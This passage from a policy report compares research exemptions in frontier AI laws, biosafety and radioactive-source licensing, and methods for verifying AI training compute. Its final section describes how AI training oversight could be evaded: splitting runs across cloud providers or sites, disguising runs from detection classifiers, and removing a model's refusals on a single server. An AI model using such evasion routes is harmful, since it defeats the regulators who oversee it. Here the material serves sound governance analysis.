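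The amendments made the universities' exemption less important. The December version prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but exempted universities. The amended law dropped that prohibition, so the exemption now frees universities mainly from publishing and reporting requirements. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the legislature finished passing the amendments on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March.

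### The tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The main House proposal would create a federal version of these laws with more tiers. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft that Representative Obernolte published in June, includes a title on frontier AI. The text of the separate FRONTIER Act followed in July. Under that bill, a developer enters a higher tier only if both its revenue and its AI spending over the previous three years exceed set thresholds.

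| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | A report on each new model, and incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a risk framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

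All three tiers start above 10²⁶ training operations. Developers don't need a licence, so the only one in the table is for the outside organisation that does the assessing.

The spending threshold identifies companies with large AI programmes better than California's revenue threshold does, and the bill's revenue threshold is low enough to cover many start-ups soon after they begin selling something. But because the bill requires both, a company with no sales can stay in the bottom tier however much it spends. A simple fix would be to drop the revenue test, since a developer that spends $1 billion on AI in three years doesn't need protection from the cost of an audit. Requiring either threshold instead of both wouldn't work, because any large university or retailer that trained one frontier model would exceed the revenue threshold.

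The bill counts spending on security and evaluation towards these totals. A company just under the $1 billion line could therefore move up a tier by testing its models more thoroughly. This incentive to test less is probably weak at that scale, but Congress could easily remove it by excluding such spending from the totals.

No tier is exempt from the bill's emergency power. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with the possibility of renewal. This is a good way to limit an exemption, because a small developer avoids most of the paperwork but the government can still act if its model turns out to be dangerous.

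The bill's definitions and reporting duties contain no exemption for universities, and the summary of all nine sections lists none. The bill applies to any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a frontier model. A university that buys computing from another state and enrols students from abroad would find it hard to argue that it isn't such an entity.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers, and the summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If a court held that the federal law displaced the RAISE Act, New York's university exemption would disappear along with the duties it applies to. A New York university that trained a frontier model would then have to report under federal law, although state law exempts it.

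### Sharing a model with researchers

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all include a rule that may help universities more than an exemption would. Under this rule, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to somebody else, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate that model. A large laboratory can therefore give a university team an unreleased model to test for dangerous abilities without first publishing a transparency report.

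This rule depends on the activity, so it covers non-profits, small companies and individual researchers as well as universities. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds "researching" the model to the list. A linguist who uses the model to study dialects probably wouldn't qualify even in Illinois, because the research is about language, not the model.

The developer still has to report serious incidents while outsiders have access, and the federal bill has stricter reporting rules. The state laws count unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, while the FRONTIER Act would count it even if nobody was hurt. If thieves copied a laboratory's weights from a university server, the laboratory would have to tell the federal government within 72 hours of learning about it, but might not have to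 tell California. The federal definition is more useful because officials can do more about a stolen model before someone uses it to cause harm.

### Where three developers would stand

Suppose three organisations each train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The first is a private university that has $3 billion a year in revenue from tuition, grants and its hospital, and has spent $200 million on AI over three years. The second is a start-up that has earned $80 million and spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years. The third is a large laboratory that had $10 billion in revenue last year and has spent $30 billion on AI over three years. The table assumes that each organisation is based in the state whose law is being applied.

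| | University | Start-up | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| New York | Exempt for academic research | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| Illinois | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |

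California and Illinois would treat the university more strictly than the start-up, though the start-up has spent more than seven times as much on AI. Their revenue threshold counts all of a developer's income, including what patients pay the university hospital. The legislators were probably thinking of companies. The federal bill ranks the three more sensibly because it also counts AI spending.

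The Illinois Act might not cover public universities. It applies to a "person", and its definition of that term ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". The University of Illinois could argue that it is part of the state government and so can't be a frontier developer. Northwestern University, which is private, couldn't make that argument. New York's Act defines "person" the same way, but its exemption covers both public and private universities. SB 53's own list of definitions doesn't include "person", so it is less clear whether the law covers the University of California.

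These cases are hypothetical because universities rarely have enough computing power. A university with 1,000 H100 chips would need about eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The university group with the 1-billion-parameter model would have no duties under any of these laws, even without an academic exemption.

Universities more often adapt a model that somebody else has trained, and the laws are less clear about this case. All three state laws count the compute used for the original training run together with any used for later fine-tuning. Read literally, this means that a student who downloads a model above the compute threshold and fine-tunes it has produced another frontier model. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers them. The student should not count as a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must have used, or intend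 to use, the threshold amount of compute, and fine-tuning takes only a tiny fraction of that. But the laws could make this clear with a rule like the European Commission's one-third limit for modified models.

### Should universities be exempt?

An institutional exemption is easy to administer. A regulator needs only a list of accredited colleges, and a university's lawyers can tell a professor in advance that the law doesn't apply. The exemption also protects useful work on AI safety, because universities test companies' models and publish what they find. They usually have less money for lawyers than the companies do, so some might stop this work if the legal risk were unclear.

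But the danger of a model doesn't depend on who owns it. If a university trained a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, its stolen weights could do as much damage as a company's. A university's weights might even be easier to steal, since academic networks have to serve thousands of students and visitors. Under the cost-benefit rule, the type of institution should matter only if it changes the chance of harm or how much a licence would reduce that chance. In the RAISE Act's findings, the legislature praises the state's universities for their research but doesn't argue that a university's frontier model would be safer.

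Unlike frontier AI laws that exempt universities, American biosafety rules treat them as places where dangerous work happens. The NIH Guidelines bind universities more tightly than companies without NIH funding, and even a public university needs a certificate to hold listed toxins.

An exemption for universities also gives companies a reason to move work there. Field's article lists several existing ties between AI companies and universities, including an Anthropic partnership that gives 50,000 Northeastern students and staff access to Claude, and a Carnegie Mellon professor's seat on OpenAI's board. Nothing suggests that companies made these ordinary arrangements to avoid regulation. But a company that wanted to avoid reporting could pay a New York university to train a model as a research project. The only obstacle is that the work must count as "academic research", a term nobody has defined.

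The full exemption seems hard to justify, though it does little harm at the present threshold. A university that can afford a $170 million training run can publish a short report and tell the state if something goes badly wrong. Exempting universities from the heavier duties seems easier to justify, since California and Illinois could impose those duties on a university merely because it runs a hospital. A narrower exemption would leave the basic duties in place but keep universities out of the upper tier unless they spent as much on AI as a large company.

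The question would become more urgent if legislators lowered the compute threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, the university with 1,000 H100s could cross it in under ten months.

### Federal control without a statute

While Congress considered these proposals, the Trump administration began influencing the release of frontier models without a new law. In June 2026 the president issued Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI. That month the government also put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but later lifted them. During the summer OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only a limited launch. In August the White House settled a framework for reviewing models before release.

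The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Companies can voluntarily submit closed models, whose weights they don't release, and the government reviews them under agreed security terms.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing* (Conner, 2026), by contrast, describes the arrangement as licensing in practice. The argument that it amounts to licensing depends on what a company expects to happen if it refuses a review. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that companies cooperate because they want to be in the government's "good graces". After June, companies could also see that the government was willing to restrict a model by other means. If a laboratory believes that releasing a model without a review will bring export controls, it will probably wait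 for the review, even if the law does not require it.

The government's position is legally correct, because nobody needs permission under the framework. The export controls were stronger, because a controlled export needs a licence, but they applied only to particular models and the government withdrew them. OpenAI's limited launch is weak evidence of pressure, since a company can have its own reasons for releasing a model slowly.

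For a developer, though, an informal system can be worse than a formal one. A licensing statute would need published standards, as *Bernstein* suggests, and a company could challenge a refusal in court. A company waiting for informal approval has no standard to rely on and no refusal to appeal.

### An exemption that nobody can read

Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and who may see the framework. This is a serious problem for a research exemption. A laboratory that holds 1 milligram of botulinum toxin knows it needs no certificate because the limit is public. If the threshold for AI models is classified or unpublished, a start-up can't find out whether its next model exceeds it without asking the government, and asking uses up much of the time an exemption is supposed to save.

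Most university groups have little reason to worry, because their models are far behind the frontier and submission is voluntary. The uncertainty matters more for a start-up whose model is nearly as capable as those of the largest companies. It has to tell investors and customers when the model will be ready, and it doesn't know whether to allow time for a review.

The government may have good reasons for some secrecy. Publishing a precise test for hacking ability could reveal to foreign governments what American officials fear most, and a developer might adjust its models to score just below the threshold. But the government could publish a safe harbour without revealing the test. For example, it could announce that the framework never covers a model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations, so that smaller developers would know they were exempt.

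The framework's one known exemption depends on how a developer releases its model. Axios reports that nothing in the document should be read as restricting open models once they have been released. A university that posts its weights with a paper is therefore exempt, as it would have been from the AI Diffusion rule's limits on exporting weights. The exemption also covers Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, which publish some of the strongest open models.

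Critics told Axios that this could give Chinese developers an advantage. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, replied that a voluntary scheme was never the right tool for Chinese models, and that the government was negotiating over them separately. This is a fair answer to the complaint about China, but it doesn't explain why an American company should face a review for a closed model and none for an equally capable open one. A developer can't recall a model's weights after posting them, so a review before release matters more for an open model.

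### Whom the other proposals would leave out

Congress hasn't passed the FRONTIER Act or any other federal proposal, and the proposals differ in how they would treat small developers. The duty of care that Senate negotiators want would partly adjust to size automatically, because reasonable care requires much less of a student with a small model than of a frontier laboratory. But the student wouldn't know in advance how much care is enough, so a small developer might prefer a clear exemption.

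If Congress lowered the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations, as Anthropic wants, a group of universities could raise enough money for a training run that crossed it. The definition of "large" would then determine whether they had any duties. If it counted all revenue, as the state laws do, universities would probably be the first small AI developers to face the heavier duties.

Dario Amodei's suggested waiting period would apply almost exclusively to the leading companies. The Sanders and Casar bill has no comparable limit, so whether it covered a university would depend on how the new agency defined "advanced" work.

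## Who decides that work is exempt and who checks

Outside AI, the researcher, a committee at their institution or a regulator usually decides whether a project qualifies for an exemption. Regimes also differ in whether anyone records the decision, checks the work against the record and punishes mistakes.

### Four ways to decide

| Who decides | Example | Record | Who bears the legal risk of a wrong exemption |
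|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher alone | Exempt quantities of radioactive material in the United States | Often none | The researcher |
| A committee at the institution | University boards for research on people or modified organisms | The committee's file | Mainly the institution, which can lose grants |
| The researcher, who notifies a regulator | A European laboratory's first class 1 work with modified microbes | The regulator's list | Still the researcher |
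| The regulator, in advance | Weakened strains of listed pathogens in the United States | A written ruling, sometimes published | The regulator, if the applicant told the truth |

Under all four, the public bears the physical risk.

Researchers who decide for themselves whether their work is exempt can start at once and usually know the project better than any official, but they also have a reason to find it exempt. The US Common Rule, the federal policy that protects people who take part in research, exempts many low-risk studies, such as surveys, but doesn't specify who at a university may decide that a study qualifies. The Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees the policy, recommends in its *Exempt Research Determination FAQs* that universities not let investigators decide independently, because of the potential conflict of interest.

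Some universities let researchers assess whether their own projects are exempt, with conditions. UC Irvine's *IRB Review of Human Subjects Research* offers a self-determination tool but excludes some projects from it, including those in which a team member has a financial interest to disclose. Iowa State University's *Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) also excludes teams with a conflict of interest. The University of Oregon's *Exempt Self Assessment Tool Instructions* let researchers assess their own projects, but they can't begin the research until the compliance office confirms the result.

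When a committee decides instead of the researcher, there is still a conflict of interest, though a weaker one, because most of its members work for the institution that wants the grant. In practice, committees seem to err towards caution, since people blame them when a study goes wrong but rarely when one starts late. *An Assessment of the Human Subjects Protection Review Process for Exempt Research* (Loe, Winkelman and Robertson, 2016) examined the policies of the top 50 US research institutions and found a problem of "over-compliance", with many of them putting exempt research through much the same process as research that isn't exempt.

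Under a notification system, the researcher decides whether the work is exempt and tells the regulator, which can then inspect the work or object to it. If nobody at the agency reads them, the notifications protect the public only by giving investigators a record to use after an accident.

A ruling in advance gives the most certainty. A laboratory that has weakened a listed bacterium or virus can ask the Federal Select Agent Program to exclude the new strain from regulation. The program publishes the strains it has excluded, so one ruling can serve every laboratory that uses the same strain. The exclusion no longer applies if someone restores the strain's ability to cause disease. Because laboratories have to wait for a ruling, this approach works well for unusual cases but poorly for thousands of routine projects.

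### How accurately researchers classify their own projects

The most informative test of self-classification was a pilot of an online exemption tool from 2014 to 2017. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of federal agencies and research institutions, ran it at ten universities that volunteered. Researchers answered questions based on the government's own decision charts and got a classification in less than 15 minutes on average. Each university's institutional review board (IRB), the committee that oversees research on people, independently classified the same 542 studies. The table gives the results from the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*, an article by the tool's developers.

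| What happened | Studies |
|---|---|
| The tool flagged a possible need for closer review, for example because the study involved children or the researcher's own students | About 160 |
| The answers suggested that the researcher had trouble with the definitions of "research" or "human subjects" | 120 |
| The tool processed the study fully | 264 |
| The tool and the board agreed (out of the 264) | About 214, or 81% |

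The developers argue that agreement might have been as high as 94 per cent, setting aside at least 10 cases in which the university was stricter than the federal rules and up to 23 in which the researcher misunderstood the exempt categories. It is fair to set aside the cases with stricter university rules, because the tool may have been right in them. But if the aim is to find out whether researchers can classify their own work, the misunderstandings should count, because they are the kind of error a board exists to catch. With only the first group set aside, agreement is about 85 per cent.

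Even that figure doesn't show how many of the errors wrongly exempted a study that needed review, which is the most important fact. The article does report one dangerous gap in the tool, which didn't adequately screen for sensitive information, such as drug use or crimes, in studies that could identify participants. The developers have since changed the tool to send such studies to the board.

The researchers in the pilot also had nothing to gain from a wrong answer. *IRB Wizard*, the instructions for researchers at Temple University, which took part in the pilot, states that the tool's determination is unofficial and that researchers must still submit the study in the usual way. When the answer decides whether they can start work, more researchers may slant their replies, but they may also read the questions more carefully.

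In 2015 the federal government proposed an official tool of this kind. According to *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review*, researchers and institutions resisted because they hadn't had a chance to review and validate it. The final rule didn't require such a tool. Their objection was reasonable at the time, and the pilot addresses only part of it.

Self-classification reduces a committee's workload. *Self-certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* (2017) reports that submissions to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's review board fell dramatically after it introduced a form for projects to improve the quality of care, many of which don't count as research. But the fall doesn't show that people classified their projects correctly, because submissions would also fall if people had learned which answers avoid a review.

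### How accurately committees classify

The pilot uses committees' decisions as the standard, but committees make mistakes too. *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards* (Hall, Feske and colleagues, 2020) compared the level of review that boards had given 313 approved studies with the level that the federal decision charts called for. The levels matched for 97.8 per cent of the 140 studies that went to a full board, so boards rarely gave a study the heaviest review needlessly. Together with the findings of Loe and colleagues, this suggests that excess caution is concentrated in low-risk work that the rules exempt.

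Evidence on biosafety committees, which sort experiments into the tiers of the NIH Guidelines, is much weaker. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a watchdog group critical of biodefence research, asked hundreds of these committees for the minutes of their meetings. It reported in *Mandate for Failure* that many couldn't or wouldn't produce proper records, and that some seemed hardly to meet. Outsiders can't tell whether a committee without minutes classifies experiments well, and the survey measured only record-keeping, so it can't show how often committees put experiments in the wrong tier.

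Federal funders have had similar trouble. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the health department's oversight of research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. It found that the department had given funders no standard for judging what they could "reasonably anticipate", the test in the 2017 framework, and recommended that the department write one. Without a standard, an auditor couldn't tell whether a funder had classified a project wrongly.

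### What happens after the decision

Universities often audit approved studies, but these audits can leave out exempt ones. UMBC's *IRB Post Approval Monitoring* (2025), the procedure of a university in Maryland, defines routine audits as audits of non-exempt studies, so a study that someone has wrongly classified as exempt won't be selected for one. Researchers with exempt studies at Iowa State University can use a checklist, *PI Self-Assessment* (2019). It may remind an honest researcher of a forgotten duty, but it relies on the person who may have made the mistake to find it. UC Irvine limits the exemptions that its board confirms to three years, which at least prompts a second look at long projects.

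Ohio State University's *Five Questions with Meliha Rahmani* (2021) reports 75 audits of approved studies in fiscal year 2021, of which 30 per cent led to an amendment or an event report. Many of these may have involved small discrepancies between the paperwork and the work. But exempt studies probably also drift from their original descriptions, and one that does can stop being exempt without anyone noticing.

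A random audit of exempt projects would be cheap and informative. Suppose a university has 1,000 of them and 6 per cent are in the wrong class. If auditors pick 50 at random, the chance that they find at least one error is about

1 − 0.94⁵⁰ = 95 per cent.

The university would almost certainly learn that it had a problem and roughly how large it was, though the auditors would catch only about 3 of the 60 errors. Random audits are good for deciding whether an exemption works and for keeping people honest, but regulators need something else to stop a particular dangerous project.

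Records can also help outsiders catch what officials miss. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, from a listed pathogen, and the university didn't report it as the law required. The federal government learned of the infection in 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a watchdog group, had requested the university's records. The government suspended the university's work on listed pathogens, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million. The laboratory in this case was licensed, but an exempt laboratory with no duty to keep records might have none for outsiders to request.

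### Three undercover tests of radioactive source licensing

GAO has tested three times whether someone with bad intentions could buy smaller radioactive sources. None of these sources was exempt from licensing, but the checks were lighter than for the largest sources, so the tests show how a middle tier can fail.

In the first test, which PBS (2007) reported, investigators invented a company and applied to the NRC for a licence. Nobody from the agency asked to meet them, and one employee helped them fill in the application. The investigators received a genuine licence for a small amount, altered copies of it and used them to order much more, then cancelled the orders before delivery.

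Regulators then tightened their checks on applicants. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a test in which investigators set up three fictitious companies. The controls worked in two cases. In the third, the company obtained a licence and got sellers to commit to supplying several separate amounts of radioactive material. Each amount was in category 3 of the five categories that regulators use (category 1 is the most dangerous), but together they would have reached category 2. An aggregation rule exists to prevent this, but a seller who sees only one order can't enforce it.

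In the third test, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), the investigators forged licences instead of applying to a regulator. They bought category 3 amounts of radioactive material from two American companies and refused the shipments on delivery so that the material was returned safely. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds that a third order failed because the licence was recognisably fraudulent. Better screening of applicants had moved the weak point to the sale, where a seller could rely on a paper licence.

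Three tests with a handful of attempts can't show how often a real buyer would succeed. The strictest tier's requirements may well work, but these investigations didn't test them directly. Physics Today's *Government sting acquires dirty bomb materials* explains that GAO didn't try to buy category 1 or 2 amounts because the licensing and tracking requirements are more stringent.

### The regulator's response

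GAO recommended in 2022 that the NRC immediately require sellers to confirm category 3 licences with the authority that issued them, and that it make licences harder to forge. The NRC reminded sellers of the existing rules, and its staff drafted a regulation to require this confirmation. In March 2024 the NRC's commissioners stated that they were "unable to reach a decision" on the draft, so it failed (Federal Register, 2024). The NRC formally abandoned it in April.

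NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Actions*, a later reply to GAO, defends the current rules. Sellers must already verify that a buyer's licence covers the material, and they can choose to call the regulator. Before granting a licence, officials visit applicants they don't know. A task force from 14 federal agencies and one state organisation had found no significant gaps beyond those already being addressed.

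The two agencies also disagree about what counts as harm. GAO includes the economic damage if someone contaminated part of a city, which it estimates at billions of dollars even for a category 3 amount. The NRC bases its security policy on health effects, and considers a category 3 source unlikely to kill someone who handles it without shielding. GAO's definition therefore gives a much larger H in the cost-benefit rule.

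GAO has the better argument about confirming licences, whichever value of H is right. Calling the issuing authority takes a seller a few minutes and would expose even a convincing forgery. The NRC's argument is stronger against expensive measures, such as guarding every category 3 source as closely as a category 2 source.

The NRC planned to test QR codes and digital tokens on its licences by the end of fiscal year 2025. But GAO's June 2026 letter, *Priority Open Recommendations*, reports that the agency still hadn't added security features to ensure that buyers use only valid licences, and had implemented none of GAO's priority recommendations since May 2025. GAO has also suggested that Congress consider directing the NRC to update its security measures for category 3 material.

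### Penalties and the Roth case

The best-known export control prosecution over university research is that of John Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee. Roth worked through a small company on an Air Force project to develop plasma devices that would help control drones in flight. He gave two graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, access to restricted technical data, and took project documents on a trip to China. The university's export control officer had warned him that the work was controlled.

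In 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of exporting military data without a licence. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011. Roth argued that the government had to prove he knew the data was on the military control list. The court held that the government only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful.

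The exclusion for fundamental research did not protect Roth, because the project involved restricted military data and not only results that the group was free to publish. A researcher who is unsure whether data is on the military list can ask the State Department to rule in advance. Roth's case shows the personal risk of deciding alone, especially after an expert has disagreed. It shows less about honest mistakes, because he was criminally liable only if he knew he was breaking the law. The government can impose civil penalties for export violations without proving such knowledge.

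The university's officer identified the problem, but a warning didn't stop the students from using the data. An institution that wants its experts to prevent violations has to let them suspend access to a project while they settle a dispute.

Most penalties are much smaller. In October 2026, the NRC announced a proposed $36,000 fine for Acuren Inspection, a licensed company, over four safety violations at a site in Alaska, including failures to carry out required radiation surveys (Newsroom America).

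A fine deters someone who weighs only the money if

fine × chance of discovery > money saved by breaking the rule.

If a laboratory saves $50,000 by wrongly calling itself exempt and has a 1 in 10 chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $500,000 to deter it. A $36,000 fine wouldn't be enough even if discovery were certain. People also fear for their reputations and grants, so the real deterrent is stronger than the fine alone. But an unlicensed laboratory that no inspector knows about is unlikely to be caught, and raising the penalty doesn't deter researchers who sincerely believe they qualify.

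### What closer control costs

Dias and colleagues produced the main estimate of how much security rules hindered biological research, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (2010). They compared American research on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus before and after the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002, which greatly tightened control of listed pathogens. They counted papers, authors and collaborations, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not subject to the controls, as a comparison.

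After 2002, more scientists published on the two pathogens, and they published more papers. But the research funding spent per paper rose by a factor of about two to five. Authors also left the field faster than before, which didn't happen among *Klebsiella* researchers.

The laws probably caused only part of the increase in cost. The government sharply increased biodefence funding after the anthrax letters of 2001, and sudden increases usually yield fewer papers per dollar. Some of the money may have gone to equipment, or to vaccines and drugs that take years to develop and produce few papers. The *Klebsiella* comparison can account for trends across microbiology, but not for a funding increase that mostly went to research on other pathogens. Papers are also a crude measure of what research achieves. The estimate suggests that the cost of licensing (c in the cost-benefit rule) can go well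 beyond application fees, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the two laws.

Lighter tiers cost much less, so relaxing them saves less. In May 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a new class of general licences for uses such as portable gauges, some diagnostic medicine and more laboratory tests. Users would register, pay a fee and certify that they understood the conditions, instead of applying for an individual licence. The agency estimated that the whole proposal, which also changes many other rules, would save industry and regulators a net $3 million. That is about $130 for each of the roughly 22,700 licences that the NRC and the states oversee.

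### Which arrangements catch errors

Checking evidence that the applicant didn't supply matters more than who makes the decision. The NRC itself approved the fake company in 2007, under the strictest of the four arrangements, because its officials relied on what the applicant told them. A visit to the address or a call to the authority named on the licence can catch false claims like these because the applicant doesn't control the answer.

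A review board can correct a researcher who has misunderstood the rules, but it can't easily detect a false description of the work because it usually relies on the researcher's own account. The exemption pilot suggests that such misunderstandings are common. An online tool can correct some of them if it sends confusing or sensitive cases to a person. A regulator's advance ruling also corrects them.

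Self-certification, notifications that nobody follows up and checklists that researchers complete themselves mostly record errors rather than catch them. They still have some value, because a signed statement makes it harder to plead ignorance and a list of projects gives inspectors somewhere to start. The NRC's May proposal would reduce such records for some exempt products by ending distributors' annual reports of their transfers. The agency says it would keep access to the information, which may be enough to trace a faulty product. But officials who must ask for each record are less likely to notice many small transfers going to the same place.

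## Checking AI work that needs no licence

A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and megawatts of power, while a small one looks like any other computing. An authority can therefore get a fairly good idea of who could carry out a large run, but it usually can't tell what a small laboratory is doing or why.

### What an authority can observe

A run of 10²⁵ operations that lasts 100 days needs about 2,900 H100 chips. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including the power for its share of servers and cooling, so the run needs about 4 megawatts. A run of 10²⁶ operations in the same time needs about 29,000 chips and 40 megawatts. The university group with the 1-billion-parameter model needs one server with eight chips for 52 hours.

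The table lists where an authority could look. The project sizes are rough estimates.

| Source | What it reveals | Smallest project it could reveal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Who first bought the chips, and how many | A few hundred chips | Resale and smuggling |
| Data centres | Power use, heat and construction | A few megawatts | Training spread over many sites |
| Cloud accounts | Each customer's identity and chip-hours | One chip for an hour | What the customer computes |
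| Spending | A company's AI budget | Runs that cost millions of dollars | Which work the money paid for |
| Published models | What a model can do | Any size | Models that nobody releases |
| Staff reports | Purpose, concealment and surprising results | Any size | Staff may stay silent |

Chip records are incomplete even for Nvidia, the best-known manufacturer. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers had taken the company's AI chips to China, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

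Power use is harder to conceal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that utilities already meter whole facilities, and that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the records of companies that supply data centres, inspecting sites during construction to rule out hidden rooms, and looking for implausible spending, such as an AI company that claims to use $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. But developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller clusters. If a developer divided the 4-megawatt run among ten sites, each would draw 400 kilowatts, no more than many office buildings.

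Cloud companies have the most detailed records, since they bill customers for their use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which a provider would count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. A customer could get around this by using several providers. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, which takes about 7 million chip-hours, a provider that warns at half the threshold would do so at 3.5 million. A customer who split that run equally among three providers would use about 2.3 million at each and trigger no warning, so an authority would have to add up the three accounts to detect it.

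Anyone who downloads a published model's weights can count its parameters, but can't tell from the file how many tokens the developer trained it on, and so can't work out how much computation the training took. Training a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 10²² operations on 200 billion tokens, and about 10²⁴ on 20 trillion.

Only staff are likely to know what a small project is for. A single server can be enough to remove a model's refusals or test a new optimiser, and its electricity use and cloud bill would look the same if it were running an unrelated task.

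### Proving that a run stayed below the limit

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to show that chips aren't being used for a large training run. The owner can show that the chips are incapable of such a run, or account for enough of the chips' time to rule it out.

The first way suits small laboratories. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, a fiftieth of the EU threshold. Even at twice that speed, they would reach only a twenty-fifth of it. An invoice for the chips and a declaration that the laboratory rents no others would be enough to support the exemption, and nobody would have to inspect its research.

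A university with 1,000 H100s needs the second way, because its chips could perform about 1.26 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. To show that no run exceeded 10²⁵, it would have to show that at least about a fifth of its chip-hours went to separate work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* calls this "compute accounting" and says it would likely involve a register of the jobs each data centre runs. The university probably has such a register already, since the software that shares chips among research groups logs every job. An inspector would still have to check that separate entries weren't parts of the same run.

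*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents a classifier designed to detect concealed training from measurements of how the hardware behaves. Inspectors could use a tool like this to choose which jobs to examine. Deciding a case on its output alone would be risky, because a developer who knows how it works has a reason to disguise the run.

Another option is to build the limit into the hardware. In a large training run, the chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* proposes small pods of chips whose outside connections are too slow for several pods to usefully train one model together. Inspectors could check the cables and cameras without seeing any code. A university that bought only such pods could qualify for an exemption almost automatically, though it would lose flexibility. Better methods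 for training over slow connections would also weaken the guarantee.

### Which checks exist in law

| Tool | In law | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks by cloud companies | General sanctions and export rules | A US rule on foreign customers, from 2024 |
| Registers and declarations | EU notification above 10²⁵; ownership statements in New York and Illinois from 2027 | A public federal register |
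| Independent audits | Illinois | Yearly federal audits |
| Incident reports | EU and California; New York and Illinois from 2027 | Federal reports |
| Whistleblower protection | EU and California | A clause in the June 2026 federal draft |
| Access for evaluators | EU; voluntary in the United States | Licensed verifiers |

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models with potentially dangerous abilities. The rule had not been finalized when the Biden administration left office a year later.

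Europe has the strongest power to examine a model directly. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can evaluate a model if the provider's documents aren't enough to judge compliance. It can also evaluate models with systemic risk to investigate that risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The Office can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power began on 2 August 2026.

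Part of this power extends below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. Providers of smaller general-purpose models must generally record how much computation they used in training, and the AI Office can ask to see the record. The office can therefore question a provider's claim that its model is below the threshold, but only if it has some reason to look. Open-source providers below the threshold don't have to keep this record, and the Act doesn't cover models still in development.

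The American government has access to a model only if its developer agrees. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Executive Order 14409 has officials use a classified test of hacking ability to identify "covered" models. Participating developers then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to selected partners. The hacking test could identify a dangerous model that was trained with too little compute to reach a compute threshold. But the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation wants federally funded research centres to assess the models as well, so that somebody outside the agency could catch its mistakes.

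The FRONTIER Act would make some outside checks compulsory. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan, large developers would have to publish a redacted report of their yearly audit, and the licensed verifiers that assess very large developers could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. Because the companies would pay the verifiers, the bill would require the GAO to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry.

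These checks are narrower than those in the June draft. IAPP's *A view from DC* reported that large developers would have had audits twice a year, and the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, said every large developer would have needed a licensed verifier. The draft also protected employees and contractors from retaliation if they reported violations of federal law on AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no such protection. That seems a mistake, because employees may see things that a company doesn't show its auditors.

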